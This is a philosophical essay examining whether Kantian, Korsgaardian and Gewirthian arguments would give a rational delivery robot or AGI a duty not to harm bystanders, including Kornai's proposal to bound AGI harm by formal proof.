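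Sanwoolu also asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to reason as a Kantian about a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. In Gemini's first answer, the man's maxim was to use the oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and this could not be a universal law. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, one was to use the oven just this once while working towards something more sustainable. Gemini's answer was that this maxim would probably pass, although the act was the same. Human Kantians can also change the verdict on an act by redescribing its maxim. Sanwoolu's answer, which draws on recent Kant scholarship, is that practical judgement has to pick out the relevant features of a situation and revise the maxim to include them. This seems right, but it means that the robot must already recognise the bystander's injury as relevant before the formula can help the bystander.

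### The bystander as an end

The humanity formula looks more promising. Kant says we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. By "humanity" he means the capacities to set ends and pursue them by reason, so it would belong to a rational robot but not to a human corpse. We may still use people, provided they can agree to it. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town, as a rider uses a horse, but the driver must be able to agree to the arrangement, for instance in return for a fare.

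The bystander has ends of their own and could not reasonably agree to a broken leg so that a parcel arrives a few minutes early. By taking the short route, the robot acts as though the bystander's capacity to run their own life placed no limit on its plans. The resulting duty is perfect, and the robot's armour makes no difference to it. This explanation also seems much closer to what is wrong with the short route.

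The robot is not using the bystander, since it would arrive just as quickly if the street were empty. The derivation therefore has to rest on the requirement to treat people as ends, not on the ban on treating them "merely as a means." Kant explains that humanity is an end in the sense that we must not act against it. Self-preservation, for example, is this kind of end for someone who avoids picking fights with mobsters. The requirement explains why the robot must not injure the bystander, but it leaves open how much risk a careful robot may impose on pedestrians who have never agreed to robots on their streets.

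The bigger difficulty is explaining why the robot should accept the bystander's humanity as an end for *it*. Kant claims that only something of absolute worth could ground a categorical imperative, then asserts that humanity has such worth. In a footnote he calls this a postulate and promises to support it in the last chapter, but that chapter's argument is the one with the gap. Christine Korsgaard tries to derive the worth of humanity from what agents do whenever they choose anything.

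Without some such derivation, the humanity formula supports only the weak reading, in which the duty rests on the bystander's worth. Some interpreters, including Allen Wood, think Kant meant this, since he took rational nature to have a value that justifies the moral law. Others take him to mean that moral demands have authority only because a rational will makes them, which is the strong reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty for each side. If the value of rational nature comes first, it is hard to see how autonomy alone could give morality its authority, but without that prior value it is hard to see why a rational will should make these demands at all.

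### Reasoning superbly without the moral law

Kant also says explicitly that being good at reasoning is not enough. In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, written eight years after the *Groundwork*, he distinguishes three "predispositions" in human nature. *Animality* covers drives, such as self-preservation, that do not depend on reasoning. *Humanity*, which has a narrower meaning here than in the humanity formula, is the use of reason to compare ourselves with others and seek our own happiness. *Personality* is the capacity to respect the moral law in such a way that this respect is enough by itself to move us to act.

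In a footnote, Kant denies that the capacity for morality comes with reason. He imagines a being that reasons excellently but still needs objects of desire to motivate it. It could work out which of its motives add up to the strongest, and how to get what they aim at, without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. He adds that we could not have reasoned our way to that law, however cleverly, if it were not already given within us.

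This description closely matches what people fear from a very intelligent machine. The robot in this case surveys everything it wants, settles conflicts among its goals and plans brilliantly, but it takes the short route because its calculation leaves out the bystander entirely. Kant would say that such a robot uses reason to serve other motives, and that this doesn't show whether reason alone can move it to act.

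This doesn't quite contradict the *Groundwork*, because Kant also roots personality in reason, specifically in what he calls reason that is practical of itself. He can therefore still hold that the moral law binds every being with this kind of reason, but he cannot treat a being's intelligence as evidence that it has such reason. This is a serious concession for the strong reading, whose defenders would like to start from reasoning that even an amoral agent accepts and show that morality follows. Kant agrees that there is a gap between such reasoning and morality, and he doesn't think that argument can close it.

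In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant adds that being open to duty requires *moral feeling*, a susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure at the thought that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty. Nobody can have a duty to acquire it, because someone entirely without it could not take in the idea of a duty. Kant thinks every human being has some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a Kantian could object that present AI systems lack such feelings.

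Kant, unlike Hume, does not base morality on feeling. He thinks we need moral feeling to receive the idea of duty, but the moral law is what makes acts right or wrong, and the feeling itself arises from our awareness of that law. A robot that feels nothing might therefore be unable to receive the idea of duty, however well it reasons. Or moral feeling might just be how creatures with bodily desires experience the law, in which case a being without such desires could respond to the law directly. The second Critique gives some support to the latter view, because Kant says there that a being free of all sensibility would not feel respect for the law, since nothing in it could stand in the law's way. But he has God in mind, and it would be rash to conclude that a robot is in the same position just because it also lacks bodily desires.

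### A will without an "ought"

Kant calls a will that never conflicts with the moral law a *holy will*. In a passage of the *Groundwork* quoted at length in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021), he says that a perfectly good will would be subject to objective laws just as ours is, but that we could not describe those laws as constraining it. For such a will "the ought is out of place", because it already wills what the law requires. Human beings have *duties* because they might want to do something other than what the law requires.

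If a robot were built so well that it always took the longer route and was never tempted by the shorter one, on Kant's view it might follow the moral law without having a duty to. But it would be odd if engineers could remove a robot's duty not to harm by making it reliably harmless.

For Kant, an agent has duties if its desires *could* run against the moral law, so a person whose desires all happened to agree with morality would still have duties. The delivery robot's goal of being quick counts in favour of injuring someone in the two-route case. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, make a similar point about self-driving cars, in which a rule to protect life can conflict with a lower-level rule to keep passengers comfortable. They infer that if robots could be moral agents, they would be like us, and the concept of duty would apply to them.

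A holy will is exempt from the "ought" only because it never does wrong, so no agent that has done wrong could use the exemption as an excuse. A robot that wrongs the bystander by taking the short route is not a holy will, and the "ought" applies to it.

### The dispute over Kantian machines

Some writers have seen the absence of temptation as a reason to build Kantian machines. Thomas Powers proposed in 2006 that a program could derive duties from the categorical imperative, because Kant's procedure works with rules and requires no special moral intuition. A machine would also not suffer from weakness of will, so it would do whatever it concluded it ought to do.

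Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, object that Powers has removed what makes an agent moral. They argue that a Kantian agent feels the pull of inclination, sees what the law requires, and chooses the law. They conclude that a machine, which never goes through this struggle, has no will and therefore neither autonomy nor reason in Kant's sense. This conclusion is too strong, because Kant regards a holy will as rational and perfectly good even though it does not go through the struggle either. The lack of temptation removes only the "ought". Chakraborty and Bhuyan make a stronger argument when they add that machines also lack the capacity to act out of respect for the law, since a thing can be free of temptation simply because it has no will, as a lift is.

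Manna and Nath object that programmers choose a machine's principles to please users, so the machine follows hypothetical imperatives whose end is somebody else's happiness. They compare it to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a child the same as everyone else because honesty is good for business, and so does what duty requires, but not from duty. The comparison works for a robot that spares bystanders only to protect its owner's reputation. But it is less helpful on whether the robot has a duty, because Kant never suggests that the shopkeeper has no duty to be honest. The shopkeeper is bound by that duty and complies with it for the wrong reason.

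Benossi and Bernecker also deny that robots could meet Kant's standard, which requires practical reason to govern itself. They think robots lack this autonomy, even if their decisions look moral. Jo, in *Can AI Will?*, draws on Kant's claim in the *Religion* that a desire can move a free agent only if the agent takes it up into a maxim. If I steal bread out of hunger, I have let hunger count as sufficient reason to steal. Jo argues that this requires someone who can say "I will", and who has desires, recognises them as their own and puts them in some order. Until a machine forms desires of its own and ascribes them to itself, it can calculate what is desirable without desiring it, however much more intelligent than us it becomes. On this view, a robot that correctly concluded it should take the longer route would still not have *willed* to do so.

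Ryan Tonkens raised a different kind of objection in 2009, which White's *Autonomous Reboot* sets out as a dilemma. Machine ethicists want a robot that reliably does the right thing. If they program it so that it can do nothing else, it has no free will and is not a Kantian agent. If they build a real Kantian agent, it must be able to act immorally, which is not what they wanted. They would also violate Kantian ethics by building it, because they would be creating a being with dignity in order to use it, and so treating it merely as a means.

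White agrees that a genuine Kantian machine would have to be able to act wrongly. He still argues that we must create such machines and give them rights. Benossi and Bernecker think it is permissible to prevent robots from becoming moral persons, as long as our intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature.

Whoever is right about that, Tonkens's charge that the machine is being used concerns the duties of the people who build it. A couple who have a child solely to secure an inheritance may well have wronged her, but she will grow up with the same duty not to injure people as everyone else. Likewise, a firm might do wrong by creating a rational robot to carry parcels, and the robot might then do wrong by running over a bystander.

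Sanwoolu accepts that AI has no autonomy or free will but proposes making it follow Kant's rules anyway. A small child can tell the truth because her parents forbid lying, without understanding why lying is wrong. Similarly, a machine could learn from examples how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims, and imitate it. Sanwoolu describes such a machine as morally constrained rather than morally accountable, meaning that it would follow the rules without being bound by them.

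This is a reasonable engineering aim, although the Gemini example suggests it may be hard to achieve. Sanwoolu suggests that present language models already have something equivalent to judgement, because they use context to tell the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in "he lies down". That shows they are sensitive to context, but noticing which facts in a street matter morally requires much more.

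### Determinism and design

Many of these objections rest on the claim that a machine cannot be autonomous because its program determines what it does. Kant thought that every observable event has a cause, including the movements of a human hand. He also rejected the view that people are free so long as the causes of their actions lie inside them. In the second Critique he called this a "wretched subterfuge" and said that it would give us only the freedom of a turnspit, which also turns by itself once someone has wound it up. He worried, in effect, that determinism would make people machines too. If something preserves human freedom despite determinism, a defender of machine autonomy can ask why it should not also preserve a robot's.

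Interpreters disagree about how Kant reconciled freedom with determinism. On one reading, our freedom belongs to a world beyond experience that we can know nothing about. Then no inspection of a robot's circuits could show that it lacks freedom, just as no brain scan could show that a person has it. On another reading, there is one world seen from two standpoints. A scientist explains my choice by its causes, but when I decide what to do, I have to think of the choice as up to me. A robot that really deliberated would have to think of its choice in the same way. On a third reading, an act is free if we can also describe it in terms of mental causes, particularly reason, that a purely physical description leaves out. Whether a robot's acts qualify depends on whether it has the right kind of mind. Determinism doesn't rule out free machines on any of these readings. When Kant writes that a wrongdoer's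 act is free whatever natural causes influenced him, he is talking about human beings, but he sets them apart by the kind of reason they have, not by a lack of causes.

Benossi and Bernecker, despite their conclusion, offer another reason not to rest the case on determinism. They borrow an example from Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has secretly installed a device in Jones's brain that will make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers and kills Smith on his own initiative. He could not have avoided killing Smith, yet many philosophers hold him responsible. So a robot's inability to do otherwise would not by itself show that it wasn't responsible. Kant would probably not have accepted this, since he thought that wrongdoers must have been able to do better.

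The objection from design is more specific than the one from determinism, because it says that the robot's law comes from *someone else*. But heteronomy concerns what gives a principle its authority over an agent, which can differ from where the agent got it. A girl who learns from her teacher that seven eights are fifty-six would have no reason to change her answer if the teacher later said fifty-five, because the teacher's word never made the answer correct. A robot could hold the rule against hurting people in the same way, if it can see why the rule is good. If it keeps the rule only because its makers issued it, it is heteronomous, and so is a soldier who spares civilians only because he has orders to.

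The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the requirement similarly. To count as a moral person in Kant's sense, an AI system would have to see itself as able to go beyond its instructions and as bound by standards it imposes on itself. According to the entry, we are nowhere near building such a system, and AI systems will have no moral duties of any kind for the foreseeable future. The entry also acknowledges that we would find it hard to tell whether we had built one, because Kant's arguments are mainly about how each of us must regard *ourselves*, and we extend the conclusion to other people by analogy. The analogy is unreliable for a language model, which has learned from human writing how people talk about their duties and can produce such talk whether or not it regards itself as having any.

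A better test would be to change the instructions. Suppose the makers told the robot that injuries no longer mattered, and it still took the longer route. This might only show that they had trained the habit too deeply for one new instruction to remove. But suppose it also took the shorter route past a cardboard cut-out, and gave up a mistaken view about which injuries are serious when someone argued against it. Then it would be hard to maintain that the robot avoided the short route because of its makers' authority, and a Kantian who still denied its autonomy would need a reason other than that somebody had built it.

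## Korsgaard's argument from the nature of action

Kant never fully explained why a rational agent should treat someone else's humanity as an end. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher and one of Kant's leading interpreters, tries to explain this by looking at what any agent does when it acts. Her approach is a form of *constitutivism*, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is.

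Constitutivists think that action has built-in standards, as chess does. Sliding a rook diagonally isn't a chess move, not even a poor one. If a player asks why a rook has to go straight, it is enough to answer that she is playing chess. If action has standards of this kind, constitutivists don't need a moral premise, and the standards apply to any robot that acts, whatever it wants.

Some of these standards allow for degrees of success. Builders make houses to keep out the weather, and a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. Korsgaard needs the standards of action to be like this, because people who do wrong are still acting.

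### From reflection to humanity

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) has four steps:

1. A being that can reflect on its desires needs a reason to act on any of them.
2. Its reasons come from descriptions of itself that it values, such as being somebody's friend.
3. To value itself under any such description, it must value its own rational nature.
4. Reasons are public, so it must also value the rational nature of others.

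A hungry dog attends to the food rather than to its hunger, but a person can notice her hunger and ask whether it is a good reason to eat. Once she asks, the hunger alone doesn't settle what she does. Korsgaard argues that even when people reflect briefly and then do what they feel like, they have treated the desire of the moment as a reason, and so have a principle of a sort. This makes it hard to deny that people who reflect act on principles, but it also means that very little follows from their doing so. Korsgaard uses "categorical imperative" for the bare requirement to act on some law, and "moral law" for the requirement to act on laws that all rational beings could accept together. She acknowledges that her argument up to this point establishes only the bare requirement. A robot whose law was always to save time would meet that requirement and still take the short route.

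Korsgaard also assumes that nothing is a reason until some agent's reflection endorses it. A moral realist, who thinks that some reasons exist whether or not anyone endorses them, would say that the robot can discover that the injury counts against the short route, much as it can discover that a street is closed. Kahn explains in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* that Korsgaard rejects this because, even if objective goodness were a real feature of the world, we have nothing like a Geiger counter to detect it. That worry is reasonable, but it makes her case depend on a disputed view of what values are.

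Korsgaard holds that an agent's reasons come from its *practical identity*, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. People usually have several such identities. A psychiatrist may also be a sister and a Catholic, but she keeps her patients' secrets because revealing them would be a failure as a psychiatrist. An agent's obligations come from what its identities forbid, and the deepest are those it could not violate and still live with itself.

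Korsgaard's appeal to identity fits some obligations better than others. A nurse who stops at a road accident is probably thinking about the injured driver, not about who she would be if she drove on. Korsgaard could answer that the nurse's identity explains why the driver's injuries matter to her, even if she isn't thinking about it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different objection. People sometimes do things they consider wrong and recognise them as entirely typical of themselves, so their wrongdoing doesn't seem to threaten their identity.

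People can also give up most of their identities, as when a psychiatrist retires or a Catholic loses her faith, so it is unclear why living up to one matters. Korsgaard answers that a reflective being without any practical identity would have no reasons and could not act. The need for an identity comes from being human, by which she means being reflective, rather than from any particular identity. Anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons must therefore value their own humanity. Kahn illustrates an earlier version of the argument with a piece of chocolate. Eating it is good only because I want it, and satisfying that want is good only if it contributes to my happiness. If I had gout, satisfying a want for red meat would not. My happiness, in turn, is good only if I deserve it. Korsgaard thinks this series of conditions ends with my capacity for rational choice, which I have to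 regard as unconditionally good.

But a condition of something valuable need not be valuable itself. Having been in danger is a condition of being grateful for a rescue, for example, but the danger isn't good. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) acknowledges this doubt and no longer relies on the general principle. She now argues that we value people by treating what they choose or care about as worth pursuing. If I pursue something just because it matters to me, I already value myself in this way.

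This is a better argument, though it doesn't apply to every agent. A robot might care about its deliveries only because the recipients need their parcels. By Korsgaard's test, this would show that it values the recipients rather than itself.

### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection is about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and sees nothing wrong with lying or causing pain as such. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because otherwise he could not live with himself. He endorses an identity that requires cruelty, so on Korsgaard's account he seems to have an obligation to be cruel.

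Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's obligations are in some sense real. But she holds that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would have discovered if he had kept reflecting. In her view, the rule of reflection is to continue until an answer leaves nothing more to ask. If he asked why honour matters, he would be led to his need for some identity, then to his own humanity, and finally to everyone's. *Deep Reflection* defends her along similar lines, arguing that Cohen overlooks how inadequate reflection contributes to immoral action.

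The reply works only if the last two steps of her argument do. The Mafioso might reflect until he came to value his own humanity, meaning his power to choose, and still find no reason to value his victim's. Even if he came to value everyone's humanity, he might have one obligation to spare his victim and another to hurt him. Korsgaard says in a note that her argument does not imply that more fundamental identities always override less fundamental ones, so she would need a further argument to show which obligation takes priority.

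### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard agrees with her critics that even if the robot values its own rational nature, consistency alone will not make it value the bystander's. If my humanity makes my desires reasons for me, I have to admit that your humanity makes your desires reasons for you, but not that your desires are reasons for *me*. Two people bidding for the same painting can each admit that the other has a reason to want it and still keep bidding.

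Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons are public, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about private language. Suppose a man invents a word for a sensation that he could not describe to anyone, even in principle. The word would be correct whenever it seemed correct to him, so he could never misuse it, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings because they also set a standard that one can fail to meet. In her view, speakers share reasons as they share meanings. For example, if someone calls my name in the street and I keep walking, I am now ignoring them, and I will probably feel that I owe them an excuse.

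"Public" can mean that other people must be able to understand my reasons, or that my reasons must also be reasons for them. The comparison with language supports only the claim about understanding. My chess opponent may know why I want to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let me. Korsgaard says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could learn, and that I could still have a personal one. If reasons work the same way, I can have personal reasons as long as other people could understand them.

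Korsgaard's stronger argument comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises he would resent it as well as dislike it, which means he would think his tormentor was obliged to stop. This obligation would exist simply because he was a person who objected. You are also a person who objects, so he has the same obligation to you. He could deny it only by refusing to see himself as one person among others, and she thinks he cannot do that while he hears your words as words.

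This argument comes much closer to establishing a duty not to harm. It should work on anyone who resents being hurt, because resentment includes the thought that the other person ought not to have done it. But an agent that resented nothing could refuse the comparison. If another machine rammed the robot, the robot might plan to avoid that machine without judging that it had done anything wrong, and then it would have no judgement to extend to the bystander's case. Understanding what people say doesn't seem to require treating their reasons as one's own either, since a con man has to understand his victim's reasons very well but doesn't treat them as his own.

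Kahn's reconstruction also includes a simpler argument. I value my capacity for rational choice, but not because it belongs to someone who likes coffee, so consistency requires me to respect that capacity wherever it occurs. People do, however, value things as their own. A father can treasure his daughter's drawing without having to treasure every drawing that is just as good. A Kantian could reply that the drawing matters because of his relationship with his daughter, whereas the fact that a capacity is mine doesn't explain why rational choice is valuable. An egoist would answer that he never claimed that rational choice was valuable in general. Korsgaard has not shown that he is inconsistent, and unless she can, a robot that values its own rational nature has a reason to protect itself but not yet a reason to avoid harming others.

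### Acting as one agent

Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, argues that the function of an action is to make whoever performs it into a single agent, and that only morally good action can do this. She had already compared a person to a city in *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*. A city goes to war only if its government decides to by the procedure its constitution lays down, so if a few citizens attack a neighbouring town, their city has not gone to war. Similarly, a movement is a person's own action only if it comes from the person as a whole. Korsgaard contrasts this with the view she finds in Hume, in which reason and passion fight for control and the winner moves the body. On that view, it is hard to say what makes the movement the person's own action rather than the effect of something inside them.

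Korsgaard thinks that two principles make an agent the cause of what it does. The hypothetical imperative requires it to take the means to its ends, so that it brings something about. The categorical imperative ensures that the agent itself is what brings it about. If I acted on a principle that covered only this desire at this instant, nothing would distinguish me from the desire moving me. To be someone who chooses among desires, I need a principle that I would apply again in similar cases, and such a principle is a law.

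But if only good action makes someone an agent, it is hard to see how anyone could act badly. The robot on the short route would do nothing wrong, because it would not be acting. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* lists explaining bad action as one of three tasks she faces. The other two are to show that the principles of practical reason are part of what agency is, and that they entail morality. She explains bad action by saying that actions, like houses, can be defective. A wrongdoer does act, but he is less unified as an agent than he could be.

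This describes a person who keeps breaking his own resolutions, but not a calm and methodical wrongdoer. A robot might have a policy of never delaying a parcel for a pedestrian and follow it without exception. It would be at least as unified as a kind person who keeps changing her mind. The same is true of the ideally coherent Caligula, an example that the philosopher Allan Gibbard devised and Sharon Street later took up. So being one agent may require acting on a law, but the law need not protect anyone else. To establish a law that protects others, Korsgaard again has to show that reasons are public.

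### Why be an agent?

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being fully an agent, even if Korsgaard is right that an agent that ignores the moral law is not one. He compares agency to chess, whose rules bind only people who have a reason to play and do not supply that reason. Enoch imagines a being very similar to an agent, except that it lacks whatever aim Korsgaard considers essential to agency. Told that it performs only "shmactions" and not actions, it answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent."

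A delivery robot could respond in the same way if someone told it that the short route would compromise its agency, because the parcel would still arrive sooner. To change its mind, Korsgaard would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from the standards of agency, which it has declined to accept. Enoch does not deny that such a reason may exist, but he argues that because it would have to come from elsewhere, constitutivism cannot fully explain why norms bind us. The objection applies to any standards proposed as essential to agency, since we can always imagine a similar being that is indifferent to them. Deryck Beyleveld has defended Gewirth's argument against this objection.

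In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies, as David Velleman does, that agency differs from chess because we cannot step outside it. Every other activity is also an exercise of agency, and so is deciding to start or quit one. I can stop playing chess while I consider whether it is worth playing. But if I ask whether I have a reason to be an agent, I am already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone deciding whether to commit suicide is exercising agency. Things that are outside agency, such as stones, don't raise objections to it. If a real shmagent made sounds like those in Enoch's speech, Ferrero thinks they would have no more philosophical significance than a trained parrot's recitation of it.

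Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that the shmagent might be unable to stop being an agent but could still take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero compares this to someone who moves chess pieces correctly only because somebody is holding a gun to his head. That person is pretending to play chess. But pretending is itself something an agent does intentionally, so nobody could merely pretend to be an agent.

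Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, responds that a sceptic who cannot consistently state his position may still have raised a real problem. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be inconsistent, but others who write papers still have to answer her argument. The shmagent likewise only dramatises a question that agents can ask about themselves. Enoch also denies that being unable to stop caring about something gives us a reason to care. His example is a grudging patriot who rejects nationalism but cannot help being moved when his country's tennis team plays in the Davis Cup.

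The parallel with the patriot is imperfect, because he can judge his patriotism by standards that don't depend on it, while nobody can judge the practice of weighing reasons without weighing reasons. But Enoch is right that our inability to judge the practice from outside doesn't justify it, and Ferrero accepts that agency might be unable to justify itself. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) argues that constitutivists need not worry about this, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man may have had no reason to become a father but still have reasons to look after his child. This reply seems good enough here, since we are asking what a thinking robot ought to do, not whether it ought to exist as an agent.

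The appeal to inescapability creates a different problem for Korsgaard. The only agency that nobody can argue their way out of is the ability to ask for reasons and respond to them. Ferrero does not try to derive substantive norms from this ability, and he notes that other philosophers think it is too thin to yield any. A richer kind of agency that included valuing everyone's humanity would yield a duty not to harm, but a robot could lack it and still reason well. A robot that asks why it should avoid the short route has to take the answers seriously, but this doesn't show that it has to spare the bystander.

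### Fixed goals, trained identities and copies

Korsgaard's argument does not apply to a robot that can compare routes but cannot ask whether speed is worth pursuing. Such a robot is in the position she assigns to non-human animals, and better planning would not change that, because she holds that an agent has reasons in the full sense only if it can make a law for itself. A harder case is a robot that can conclude that speed doesn't matter, but whose conclusions never affect where it goes. Korsgaard thinks that reflection can have authority over an agent without controlling it, as with an addict who deplores his habit. But the addict can at least ask someone to hide the bottle. The robot can do nothing about its goal, so it is more like an observer of its own behavior.

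Suppose that developers have trained a robot to think of itself as a courier who never lets a customer down. The identity can come from training, since people do not choose to be born daughters or Norwegians either. Korsgaard's argument starts if the robot values itself as a courier, can ask why being a good one matters, and could give up the identity if it found no satisfactory answer. Talking fluently about professional pride is not enough if "courier" is only a word in the robot's instructions. Training might also determine where the robot stops reflecting. Korsgaard tells the Mafioso to keep asking questions, but developers might have rewarded the robot for stopping at "because I am a courier".

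A company could also run the same program in a thousand robots. Each has its own body and has to settle on one route, so if each deliberates for itself, the argument starts separately for each of them, as it would for a thousand people with identical upbringings. Even a copy that exists for only one delivery needs some unity over time, because it has to stick to its decision until it arrives. If the robots decide together by a settled procedure, the agent may be the whole fleet, like the city that goes to war. If each robot's choices vary at random and it keeps to no principle from one moment to the next, there is no agent for the argument to start from. Keshet's complaint that a language model may defend promises in one conversation and attack them in the next is evidence against a single agent behind all the conversations, but there could still be an agent within one of them.

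Copying makes it harder to argue that a robot that values its own humanity must also value the bystander's. A human egoist has to explain why only his own reasons should count for him. A copy could treat the reasons of all thousand robots as its own, since they share its goals and its history up to the moment of copying. Its reasons would then be public among the robots, but it could still regard the bystander's broken leg as no concern of its own.

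## Gewirth's argument from an agent's own needs

Korsgaard had trouble getting from the value an agent places on itself to a reason not to harm anyone else. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) started from what an agent needs. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose, however selfish, has to claim rights to freedom and well-being, which he called generic rights, and contradicts themselves if they deny these rights to others. His conclusion is the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, the principle requires agents to respect "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself", where recipients are the people an action affects.

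Researchers have applied this argument to AI more directly than Kant's or Korsgaard's, partly because it assumes little about the agent. A robot would only have to pursue purposes voluntarily and reason consistently about what that involves. It would not have to feel anything, value its own humanity or already care about fairness.

### What an agent cannot consistently deny

Gewirth called his method *dialectically necessary*. A claim is dialectically necessary for an agent if the agent cannot reject the claim without implying that it is not an agent. Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's main defender, defines such a claim in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* as one that I must accept or else fail to understand what it is for me to be an agent.

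Suppose a woman is hunting for her keys in a dark room. She knows she won't find them without a light, but she says she has no reason either to switch one on or to stop looking. She seems not to have understood what looking for something involves. Beyleveld concludes that every agent must accept what he calls the Principle of Hypothetical Imperatives: if you need something to achieve your purpose, you ought either to get it or to give up the purpose. The woman may still leave the light off, because people can ignore a claim even when they cannot consistently reject it.

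Gewirth's argument is therefore entirely in the first person. Each step states what the agent must accept, and none assumes that other people matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gewirth tries to prove only that every rational agent must believe that all agents have rights, not that they actually have them. Gewirth thought this was enough, because he held that an agent ought to do whatever it is rationally justified in thinking it ought to do. If he is right, he has established the strong reading, on which the duty not to harm comes from reason alone.

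### From one purpose to everyone's rights

Kornai (2014) lists the main steps in *Bounding the impact of AGI*. The numbers are Beyleveld's, and gaps in the numbering mark steps that Kornai leaves out.

- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose.
- (2) My purpose is good, by my own standards.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
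- (5) I have a right to my freedom and well-being, even if nobody else has a right to theirs.
- (9) Other agents have a right to their freedom and well-being.
- (13) Every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being.

The delivery robot in the two-route case is carrying a parcel across town, so it has a purpose, but it is harder to say whether it acts *voluntarily*. For Gewirth, an agent must control its behaviour by its own unforced choice, and someone who lacks this control is only a tool of other people. A robot that could never question its instructions might therefore fail at step (1). Kornai sets a lower bar and accepts any machine that performs what computer scientists call nondeterministic computation, in which the program allows more than one next step. But randomness is not choice, as Keshet argued of language models, so the argument needs a robot that could have declined the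 delivery and decided to make it.

"Good" in step (2) means only "worth achieving". A burglar thinks his burglary is good in this sense, or he would not commit it. The robot shows that it considers the delivery worth making when it sets off.

Step (3) covers whatever an agent needs to act at all, or to have much chance of success, regardless of what it wants. For the robot, freedom means that nobody seizes its controls or lies to it about the streets. Gewirth divides well-being into three levels. *Basic* well-being includes life, health and physical integrity. *Nonsubtractive* well-being means keeping the abilities one has, which theft and broken promises threaten. *Additive* well-being means gaining new abilities, for instance through education. A robot needs electricity rather than food, but this doesn't affect the argument. Beyleveld points out in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*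 that peanuts nourish some people and endanger others, and that an agent with a different biology might not need our air.

An agent that needs freedom and well-being to achieve what it wants has to count them as good, which gives step (4). To allow for a robot that doesn't mind being scrapped, Beyleveld adds a condition, so that I ought to defend my freedom and well-being unless I am willing to accept general damage to my ability to act. The robot can let its owner scrap it, but it cannot consistently say that it has purposes and that losing the ability to pursue them is irrelevant to those purposes.

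The robot will not deliver anything if a passer-by pulls out its battery. Gewirth infers that the robot must accept that other people *ought not* to pull out its battery against its will, which amounts to claiming a right. At step (5) this right is only *prudential*, because the robot claims it for its own purposes and has not yet granted anything to anyone else.

Gewirth extends the right to other agents by asking what entitles the robot to claim it. Suppose the robot answers that it has the right because it is the fastest courier in the fleet. Then it must accept that it would lose the right if its motor wore out. But the first five steps apply equally to a slow robot, so it would still have to claim the right. The same reasoning rules out every other feature the robot could lack while still being an agent, so being an agent must be enough. The bystander is also an agent, so the robot must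 grant the bystander the same right.

The robot must therefore take the long route. A broken leg would deprive the bystander of basic well-being, whereas the robot can act without the few minutes it would save. When rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whatever agents need most to act successfully. For example, a person must save a drowning child even if doing so ruins their clothes. If the robot took the short route, it would deny the bystander something it necessarily claims for itself.

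### Kornai's proposal

Kornai hoped to use Gewirth's argument to limit the damage that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do. Mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so no machine can do it, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. Kornai wanted to bind AGIs to ethical principles in the same way. If someone could turn Gewirth's 380-page argument into a formally verified proof, every AGI able to follow it would be subject to its conclusion. For such machines, Kornai writes, the proof would "trump" the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

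The Principle of Generic Consistency would not make an AGI promote human values or work for our benefit, and it would leave many moral questions open. Kornai sums up what it would require as *primum nil nocere*, "first, do no harm", and thinks this is about as much as we can reasonably expect from autonomous beings.

The comparison with squaring the circle is misleading, though, because a machine will fail to square a circle even if it rejects the proof, whereas a robot that rejects Gewirth's proof can still take the short route. Even a flawless version of his argument would show only that the robot has a duty, not that it will comply. Kornai is aware of this and spends much of his paper on difficulties that would remain if the proof were perfect.

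### Recognition, self-contradiction and the missing "I"

An AGI might accept that all agents have rights but deny that humans are agents. People have often denied this status to their opponents by declaring them subhuman, and few of us worry about the purposes of termites. Kornai suggests that engineers could build the ability to recognise agents deep into the machine, as evolution seems to have done in primates. Or perhaps someone could prove that a rational agent must treat anything that looks and acts like an agent as one.

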